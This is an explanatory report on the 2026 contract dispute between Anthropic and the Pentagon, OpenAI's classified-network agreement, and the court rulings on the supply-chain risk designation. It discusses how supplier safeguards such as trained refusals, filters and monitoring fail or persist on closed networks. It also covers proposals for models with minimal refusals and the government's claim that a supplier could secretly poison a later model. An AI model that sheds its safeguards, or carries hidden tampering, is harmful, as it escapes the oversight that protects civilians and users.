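Most military staff who use a frontier model directly do so for office work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers commercial models to its more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini was the only frontier model on it until 31 August 2026, when the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok. The Pentagon now attributes Grok to a company called Starshield AI. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both new models have Level 5 authorisation, so staff can use them for sensitive but unclassified material. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, until its dispute with Anthropic.

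More than 1.7 million people had joined GenAI.mil by the end of August, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. The figure doesn't show how many use the site regularly. The Pentagon recommends ChatGPT Mil for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one example given to Vincent was filling in travel forms.

Officials say that offering several models prevents "vendor lock", or dependence on a single supplier. Having several models also weakens each supplier's position in a disagreement over permitted uses. If Google withdrew Gemini, staff could write their memos with ChatGPT, but the Pentagon had no such easy substitute for Claude on its classified systems in early 2026.

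### Where a supplier can set limits

A supplier can restrict a military customer's use of its model at several points, but some of these limits fail on a closed government network.

| Limit | If the supplier hosts the model | If the government runs it on a closed network |
|---|---|---|
| Contract clause | Binding, and the supplier may notice a breach | Still binding, but the supplier may never learn of a breach |
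| Usage policy | The supplier can enforce it by closing accounts | Binding only if the contract includes it |
| Trained refusals | Work, and the supplier can adjust them | Work until someone retrains or replaces the model |
| Filters on prompts and answers | Work, and the supplier can update them | Work only while the government keeps them switched on |
| Hosting and monitoring | The supplier can watch traffic and suspend users | Lost |
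| Supplier's staff on site | Useful but seldom essential | Effective only while the government admits them |

On a closed network, trained refusals are the only restriction on users that works without anyone's continuing cooperation, because they are part of the model's weights. Suppliers value them for this reason, though they irritate buyers. One document The Intercept received described models that OpenAI would supply with "minimal refusal rates" in some national security work. OpenAI told The Intercept that this was an early Pentagon draft and that the signed agreement did not contain the phrase. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. TechRadar's *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system with fewer refusals* adds that a Pentagon lawyer confirmed the document and then withdrew the confirmation.

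OpenAI has not published the whole contract, so outsiders can't tell which version is right. But even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the wording. Khlaaf thinks the wording probably meant a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have meant something milder, since a model trained for the public may refuse ordinary military questions that an officer has good reason to ask, such as how a particular missile works.

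OpenAI says it keeps several other limits even on classified networks. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company runs and updates its own filters, provides the model only through the cloud, involves engineers and safety researchers with security clearances in the work, and can terminate the contract if the government breaks the terms. Anthropic, by contrast, told the court that it loses access to Claude once the military deploys it. If both descriptions are accurate, OpenAI kept more day-to-day control than Anthropic had, although the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over control.

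No independent evidence shows how well OpenAI's arrangement works. Staff with security clearances may see a forbidden use but be unable to describe it to the public or to managers without clearances. The company would then have to decide whether to end an important contract even though few of its leaders might know the relevant facts.

In March 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans to their contract, and OpenAI said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement to use its services. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept that he had no confidence in the contract's language and did not believe parts of it. He said that excluding those agencies would seem to rule out urgent intelligence work in the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic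 partly funds, but his point about the agencies does not depend on that.

The Pentagon has since started to ask suppliers for more information about the limits they set. In October 2026 it issued template contract terms to implement President Trump's order against "woke AI" (MeriTalk, *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*). Contracting officers may request a firm's usage policy and, depending on the risk, details of its training, content moderation and safeguards. A supplier has 15 business days to respond to a notice that an output seems to break the rules on truthfulness and neutrality. The terms concern political bias, but they will also tell the Pentagon more about the restrictions built into the models it buys.

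### What Directive 3000.09 requires

OpenAI's contract bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". How much that clause prohibits depends largely on Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons that the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last made major revisions to in January 2023.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let the people in charge of them exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The Pentagon has deliberately kept "appropriate" flexible, and exercising judgment does not have to mean approving each shot. A commander who decides where, when and why to release a weapon may have exercised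 enough judgment, even if the weapon selects the targets.

Most of the directive's practical demands concern testing and approval:

- Developers must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to defeat it. They must test it again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning.
- Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and three must approve them again before use in the field. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in an urgent military need.
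- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, generally do not need the senior review.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover cyber operations or software that is not part of a weapon system. A model that ranks targets for an officer to approve can therefore influence a strike without being an autonomous weapon. Because the directive is Pentagon policy, the secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although he must notify the defence committees within 30 days.

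OpenAI responds that its contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limits. The published text only partly supports this. The sentence on testing gives the directive's date, but the sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The larger problem is that the policy permits autonomous weapons that pass review, so a clause that forbids only what the policy forbids adds little.

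OpenAI's technical argument is stronger. The company says that fully autonomous weapons would need a model installed on the weapon itself, and that the contract covers only cloud deployment. A drone that relies on a model in a distant data centre is slow to respond, and an enemy can jam its connection. This makes such a weapon impractical in many battles, though still possible in some.

### How the firms' policies changed

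The first big dispute over selling AI to armed forces was about Project Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017 to analyse drone footage with computer vision. Google supplied some of the technology under a contract worth about $9 million. Thousands of its employees protested and some resigned. In June 2018 Google decided not to renew the contract and published AI principles, in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It did not rule out other military work.

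Palantir took over the work on Maven after Google left, and by May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the contract ceiling for the Maven Smart System to $1.3 billion. The system now combines satellite images, intercepted communications and other data, marks possible targets on a screen, and can send a person's decision to fire directly to a weapon. During the 2026 war with Iran it reportedly used Claude to suggest and rank targets. Court filings in June showed that it had also used a government version of Grok.

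Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses outright. OpenAI then removed those words but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to allow national security work such as cybersecurity. The change replaced a ban on a type of customer with a ban on types of use, which is much harder to apply from outside because OpenAI would have to know what a military customer planned to do with its services, not just that the customer was military.

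Meta's policy for Llama, its family of open-weight models, prohibited military use. In November 2024 the company made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors, and it extended this to some close allies. Days before the exception, Reuters had reported that Chinese researchers with links to the People's Liberation Army had adapted an older Llama model for military purposes, despite the ban. Meta could not see or stop what others did with the weights, so its permission mattered mostly to users who respect licences, such as American defence contractors.

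Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments that share democratic values should work together. Competition with China and the prospect of government business gave all these firms reasons to change. By then, refusing military work also looked less effective than in 2018, because Maven had continued without Google and several rivals now wanted military customers.

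### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Microsoft has shown that a supplier can still enforce its terms against a state. In August 2025 the Guardian and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a vast scale in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September the company announced that its review had found evidence for parts of the report, and that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its other work for the Israeli military, including cybersecurity, continued.

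Microsoft could act because it hosted the services, and it could not have done the same to a model on a closed Israeli network. But hosting the services did not enable it to discover the problem. Microsoft said that it did not read the stored content because it respected its customer's privacy, so its review relied on business records such as accounts and internal messages. It credited the Guardian with information that it could not have obtained itself. A supplier that promises confidentiality may need a journalist or an employee to tell it that a customer is breaking its rules.

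Microsoft's decision to cut off the services probably had a limited effect on the surveillance. According to the Guardian, the unit had moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first report, well before the cutoff, and planned to store them with Amazon. Microsoft also took a smaller commercial risk than an American firm takes when it refuses the Pentagon. Israel could move its own business elsewhere, but it had no power to make Microsoft's American customers do the same.

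## The dispute over "all lawful purposes"

Whereas Microsoft enforced terms that its Israeli customer had already accepted, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a military contract should contain any such terms. The dispute began in autumn 2025, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

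On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy. Defense One (2026) reports that his AI strategy gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Officials used that phrase, "all lawful uses" and "all lawful purposes" interchangeably to mean that the supplier may set no limits beyond those already in law.

### What each side asked for

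Anthropic had narrowed a longer list of exceptions to two. By January 2026, its usage policy for military customers permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the exceptions publicly on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, though he supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because he considered current models too unreliable. He thought such weapons might one day be critical to national defence and had offered to help the Pentagon make them reliable, but it had not accepted. Anthropic might therefore have dropped the weapons exception as the technology improved, although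 Amodei also wanted forms of oversight that did not yet exist.

Amodei said he was not asking for a say in military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it found the two exceptions unacceptable.

The Pentagon said it had no intention of conducting mass surveillance or removing humans from targeting decisions (Fortune, 2026). It wanted the contract to leave both questions to the law. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it would not let "ANY company dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions" (Fortune, 2026).

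Neither side claimed to want what the other feared, but they still could not agree on a text. The Pentagon's best argument was about who would interpret the exceptions in an emergency. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for it, told the court that Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to do anything that crossed a red line. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, describes an exchange that month in which Michael asked what would happen if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help to stop them, and Amodei's answer outraged him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) found that the two sides gave very different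 accounts of such a discussion.

If Michael's account is right, he had good reason to object, because there is no time to call a supplier when missiles are minutes away. But a written exception for missile defence would have covered that case, and Albergotti reports that Anthropic offered one. Michael didn't want to treat missile defence separately, and told Amodei by email that the Pentagon saw "no distinction" between defensive and offensive weapons. The court later found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond the usage limits.

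### The use of Claude in Venezuela

In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Albergotti reports that the military used Claude in the raid, and that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about a query to Palantir about that use. The military got Claude through Palantir.

This is probably the incident behind Michael's complaint, in a memorandum of 2 March, that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active military operations. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California names neither the operation nor the software vendor involved. Michael told the court that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to the vendor. He didn't say whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the operation's legality or something else, and he identified nothing that Anthropic had done to stop the use. Before the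 government took any action against the company, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

One comment to a reseller is weak evidence that Anthropic wanted a veto. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so asking the reseller was one of the few ways it could check whether its customer was following the terms. Officers who had just carried out a secret raid would understandably dislike such questions.

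### The deadline and the refusal

The talks deteriorated in January. The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes Michael as calling Anthropic's guardrails "just not workable" and offering the company "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei kept the two exceptions. In an email of 15 January, he wrote that they came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the department's military expertise. Both sides also argued their case in public. Amodei published a long essay that month calling for firm limits on AI abuses by democracies, and the press quoted Hegseth as saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

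Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, described the meeting in a court declaration that the Pentagon did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei later called these threats contradictory because one implied that Claude was a danger and the other that it was indispensable.

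The Pentagon sent a last draft shortly before the deadline. Amodei told Michael that it seemed to "completely remove our redlines". An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the new wording came with "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will". In his statement of 26 February Amodei wrote that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Michael replied on X that Amodei had a "God-complex" and wanted to control the US military himself.

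### Why "lawful" did not settle the matter

American law permits a good deal of the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude, so accepting "all lawful uses" would have meant giving up some of its restrictions.

The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that the government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a week or more of a customer's location records. Data brokers sell similar information, much of it from phone apps and advertising networks, and federal agencies have taken the view that they, like any company, may buy it without a warrant. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator so in 2021. In April 2024 the House passed a bill to require a court order for such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

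Amodei's main example was purchased data. An agency can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations. Each record is fairly harmless alone, but a capable model can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. David Bader, a computing professor quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), says that building profiles of millions of people from billions of data points "used to be computationally impractical". Congress had little reason to forbid such profiling while no agency could do it.

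The word "surveillance" makes this worse. Most people would say that an agency is watching them if it compiles their movements from purchased data. The main surveillance statutes, however, deal far more with intercepting communications and collecting information than with analysing what an agency already holds. An official could sincerely deny any plan for mass domestic surveillance and still intend to use a model to analyse purchased records on millions of Americans. President Trump's memorandum of 6 June 2026 has the same weakness. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, it bans the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, which does not cover lawful analysis.

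The law is even looser on weapons. No American statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 allows them after testing and review. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official whom Yudilevich quotes on a *Times of Israel* blog, says the US military has used them for more than 40 years. The Phalanx gun on navy ships, for example, can detect and shoot down an incoming missile without a sailor's approval.

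The Phalanx follows fixed rules against a narrow class of targets, so the navy could test it thoroughly. A language model that had to tell fighters from civilians in a city would be far harder to test, but no American law bans it for that reason. The law of war forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon, but it doesn't set a standard of reliability for AI. A commander who honestly and reasonably trusted a faulty model might therefore kill civilians without breaking any law.

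### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February for the use of its models on classified networks. Fortune (2026) reports that it accepted the "any lawful use" language just hours after Anthropic's talks had failed. OpenAI published the main clauses the next day:

- The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety and oversight protocols.
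- The system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Before any use in autonomous or semi-autonomous systems, it must pass rigorous testing under Directive 3000.09.
- It will not take over other high-stakes decisions for which the same authorities require a human's approval.
- In intelligence work, the handling of private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment, two intelligence statutes, the main executive order on intelligence, and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The system may not be used for "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information, "as consistent with these authorities".
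- The Pentagon may not use it for domestic law enforcement, except as permitted by other law and by the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of troops as police.

All the prohibitions in this first version depend on limits that already existed. The one on monitoring, for example, bans "unconstrained" monitoring but not monitoring that follows the listed rules, and those rules could still allow the use of purchased data.

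On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added a stronger clause on surveillance. It bans intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals, including "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" with commercially bought personal data. Amodei had used this practice as his example, so within days the Pentagon had given OpenAI something close to what Anthropic wanted. The clause doesn't contain the word "mass", so in that respect it covers more than Anthropic's exception did. But it applies only to intentional surveillance, and it begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it still allows whatever the law allows.

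The parties announced no change to the clause on weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, point to the words "consistent with applicable law" in the general permission. Without a date, those words would most naturally mean the law at the time of use, which further weakens OpenAI's claim that later changes would not loosen the limits.

The table shows the basis for each company's limits. It lists the terms Anthropic wanted to keep, and OpenAI's published agreement with its amendment.

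| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Contract: no mass surveillance of Americans, even where lawful | Contract, tied to existing law: no deliberate surveillance of US persons, including with purchased data |
| Autonomous weapons | Contract: no lethal autonomous warfare, even where lawful | Existing law and policy: barred only where these require human control. Technical control: cloud deployment only |
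| Other high-stakes decisions | No separate exception | Existing law and policy: human approval where these already require it |
| Training of the model | Technical control: some safety training built into Claude Gov | Technical control: no models without safety training |
| Filters and monitoring | Almost none: the system scores the risk of prompts but cannot block them, and Anthropic cannot see the scores | Technical control: OpenAI runs and updates its own filters |

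Anthropic had the stronger wording but almost no way to enforce it. The court called Anthropic's limits on military use purely contractual. OpenAI accepted weaker wording, at least on weapons, but says it is better able to detect and block forbidden uses.

### The critics and OpenAI's reply

Built In's *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* asks why the Pentagon would agree to terms it had recently rejected from Anthropic. Critics, including Amodei, suspected that it hadn't, and that OpenAI had made substantive concessions while keeping the language of red lines. In a memo to his staff that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and much of its and the Pentagon's messaging "just straight up lies". The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the memo's tone, saying that he had written it within hours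 of a very bad day for the company and that it did not reflect his considered views.

OpenAI replied that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. It argued that other laboratories had relied mainly on usage policies, whereas OpenAI also had its technical controls and cleared staff. It said the Pentagon regarded mass domestic surveillance as illegal and had no plans for it. OpenAI had asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms and had told it not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

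The critics are right about the weapons clause. Their case on surveillance was strong against the first version but is weaker against the amended text. OpenAI's assurance that the Pentagon considers mass surveillance illegal doesn't help much, because the disagreement is about which activities count as surveillance.

OpenAI's technical safeguards are harder to judge from outside, and they make the Pentagon's behaviour puzzling. If OpenAI's filters can stop a forbidden use, the Pentagon accepted a greater practical restraint from OpenAI than Anthropic ever imposed on its use of Claude. Officials may have objected less to restraint than to a supplier claiming the right to set the rules. They may also have expected the filters never to block anything they wanted to do.

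### Other companies and their employees

xAI had joined before OpenAI did. Albergotti reports that it was already on board when Hegseth met Amodei. In early March the Pentagon was still trying to bring Google's models into classified systems, according to Fortune (2026), which quotes Michael as saying that he wanted to give all the companies "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". The Next Web notes that Michael's financial disclosures showed shares in xAI. This doesn't prove that they influenced him, but he was negotiating with one of xAI's competitors.

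Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and others followed with the agreements for classified networks that the Pentagon announced in May. Hegseth's strategy required "any lawful use" language in all such contracts, so these agreements presumably contain it. It is much less clear whether any of these companies obtained additional limits, as OpenAI did on surveillance.

Before the deadline, employees of OpenAI and Google signed an open letter in support of Anthropic (O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). Their position was milder than that of the Google employees who protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a military contract they opposed altogether. The 2026 signatories were defending a company that already supplied the armed forces on a large scale and objected to two uses. Some customers also reacted to OpenAI's announcement. Uninstalls of ChatGPT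 rose by nearly 300 per cent in the following days, and Claude was for a time the most popular app in the United States, according to Built In.

### Targeting and the Minab school strike

The exceptions would still have allowed most military uses of Claude, including some of the most lethal. In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Amodei discussed both Claude's reported role in targeting during the war with Iran and a strike on a school in the city of Minab. Amnesty International has described the attack as an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, including 120 children, and Human Rights Watch has called for a war crimes investigation.

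Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with the strike. He said any such use would not have violated the company's red lines.

His answer fits the terms he had defended in February, because the exception for weapons did not cover a model that only suggests targets, however heavily an officer relies on it. It also counts against Hegseth's charge that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". A company with that aim is unlikely to have accepted terms that gave it no way to find out about such a use of its model or object to it.

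The reliability argument has an awkward consequence for Anthropic's supporters. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets alone, some of its suggestions to officers will also be wrong. The exception for weapons assumes that an officer will notice these errors, but one working through a long list of targets in wartime may approve them. The exception therefore protected civilians only against the errors of a machine acting alone.

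### The president's order

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, 73 minutes before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that he was directing every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". The Pentagon and other agencies that depended on Anthropic's products would have six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was not helpful during that time. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

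The order extended far beyond the armed forces. It would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) points out. Agencies began to comply the same day. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on the AI service it runs for other agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. State Department staff were told "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury removed the models within a week, and the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

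Michael was still negotiating on the morning of 4 March, when he sent Amodei a message that appears to have included new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". That same day, Anthropic received the formal letter designating it a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026) reported on 5 March that the talks had resumed. Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition, but the two sides did not reach a deal.

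A federal judge blocked the president's order on 26 March. In April the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model. The Pentagon kept removing Claude, and in September it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven.

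## Excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk: two statutes and two rulings

The Pentagon could have stopped using Claude without any special power, by ending its agreement with Anthropic and moving to other suppliers. Anthropic had offered to help with the move. Hegseth instead designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, both of which also let him exclude Anthropic from work that other companies do for the Pentagon. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the other in September.

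### The two statutes

Congress enacted what is now section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's systems open to attack. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) of 2018 created a similar exclusion power that civilian agencies can also use, in section 4713 of title 41 of the US Code.

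| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The defense secretary and the secretaries of the armed services | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Definition of the risk | That "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | That "any person may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
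| Products covered | Information technology for national security systems, such as intelligence, command and weapons systems | Information technology generally, including cloud services |
| Required findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus a statement of which purchases the exclusion covers |
| Notice to the supplier | None required before the decision | Notice of the recommendation and, where security allows, its basis, with 30 days to respond; the agency may postpone this in an urgent case |
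| Reach over contractors | The Pentagon can exclude the supplier as a subcontractor on national security systems | The agency can make contractors exclude the supplier from subcontracts on covered purchases |
| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit directly |

One statute covers an "adversary" who "subverts" a system, which plainly means an enemy. The other covers "any person" who "manipulates" a product, which could mean an enemy, a criminal or an ordinary supplier, depending on how broadly a court reads "manipulates". Neither statute lets the Pentagon forbid a contractor to deal with the excluded company in the contractor's other business.

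Agencies had rarely used these powers before Anthropic's designation. Lawfare, a website on national security law, found only one publicly reported earlier use, in September 2025.

### What the Pentagon decided in March

Hegseth announced the designation on X on 27 February, and his officials produced the supporting documents the following week. Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, wrote a four-page risk analysis dated 2 March. Hegseth signed two determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice of both the next day. One, under section 3252, excluded the company and its affiliates from national security systems, as contractor or subcontractor. The other, under section 4713, excluded them from the Pentagon's covered purchases. Both took effect immediately. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told every part of the department to remove Anthropic's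 products within 180 days and to write the ban into all current and future contracts.

In his analysis, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour mid-operation, which would leave the Pentagon with "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He also argued that the company had shown itself untrustworthy. In his account, the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it asked for a part in operational decisions. He said the risk became unacceptable when the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and questioned a use of Claude during a military operation.

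The Pentagon's security agency had previously vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it to support top-secret work, while the two disputed limits were already in force.

Hegseth's post on X went further than either determination by forbidding every military contractor from conducting "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this would have made Amazon choose between its Pentagon contracts and supplying Anthropic with computing power. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed such an order, but it never withdrew the post and declined to accept an injunction against it.

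### The injunction of 26 March

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to a section 4713 determination. In the other case, filed in San Francisco, it challenged the section 3252 designation, Hegseth's post and President Trump's order to all federal agencies. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on 26 March. She delayed her ruling's effect by seven days so the government could appeal, and said the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers by lawful means, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. The government appealed on 2 April but did not seek an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

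The government's description of the danger changed during the case. On 17 March Michael told the court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. Anthropic replied that it could do neither once the model was on a military system. In his next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that the threat was "model poisoning", in which Anthropic would secretly tamper with a later version before delivering it.

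### Judge Lin on the statute

Lin gave final judgment on 27 August without a trial, because she found no material facts in dispute. She read section 3252 as directed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions" on contract terms. On that reading, a supplier's open refusal to allow a use does not meet the definition of a supply-chain risk. Michael had written that Anthropic's terms did meet it because they amounted to an "operational veto".

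The government's lawyers had a better argument, that a company so opposed to the Pentagon's plans might later turn to sabotage. Lin found nothing to support it. The government accepted that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and it didn't claim that an audit had found anything malicious in Anthropic's existing products. Undisputed evidence showed that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new Claude model before using it. Many software suppliers could hide something in an update. In Lin's view, Anthropic differed from them only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

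She also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that Congress and the Pentagon's own rules required. He declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered them. His letters to six congressional committees left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. The regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Hegseth relied on one by Michael, who was still negotiating the contract. Michael said that a reorganisation had given his office this task, but the Pentagon had not changed the regulation.

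The obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, but the Pentagon replied that Anthropic could still be a subcontractor. Lin pointed to an ordinary procurement rule that bars contractors from giving subcontracts over $45,000 to a company that the government has suspended or debarred. But the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and a general-purpose model might well be one. The Pentagon may therefore have needed another way to keep Anthropic out of subcontracts, though Michael had not mentioned this in March.

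Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext. Michael had written his analysis one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the result, and on 4 March he was still telling Anthropic that a deal was very close. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. The government had since discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model in several sensitive roles, which it would probably not have done if officials expected Anthropic to sabotage its software.

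### Judge Lin on speech and fair procedure

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing a company for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in such speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech.

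The government argued that the dispute was a contract negotiation and didn't involve speech. Lin disagreed, because Anthropic had taken part in a public debate about how the state should use AI. She relied mainly on the government's own words as evidence of its motive. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael had listed its conduct in the press among his reasons for calling it a risk.

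The government's best reply was that the Pentagon would have reached the same assessment if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin answered that Anthropic's limits had been in force for two years without anyone calling the company a risk, and that Hegseth first threatened the designation after the dispute had become public. She held that the more lenient test for restrictions on the speech of government employees and contractors did not apply to penalties this broad, and that the government would have failed it anyway. At the hearing, she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, and its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

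The Fifth Amendment generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government both damages its reputation and takes away a legal right, such as the right to compete for federal contracts. Anthropic knew the Pentagon disliked its terms, but it learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. Lin thought prior notice would have mattered because Michael had misunderstood the technology, and Anthropic could easily have corrected him. An emergency might have justified acting before giving notice, but the government had not shown one.

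She relied on a D.C. Circuit ruling issued nine days earlier in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company". The appeals court held that the Pentagon should have let Hesai see and answer the unclassified evidence first.

Although Anthropic won on other claims, Lin rejected its broad argument that the president had no power to issue his order, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had taken no action or only interim steps. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the other case, argued that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it does less to explain why the Pentagon needed a finding of sabotage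 risk, which section 3252 requires.

### The D.C. Circuit refuses to wait

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 11 March to suspend the section 4713 designation. The court refused on 8 April but agreed to hear the case quickly. The judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted by MeriTalk, against the danger of interfering with military supply during a war. Their order already described Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

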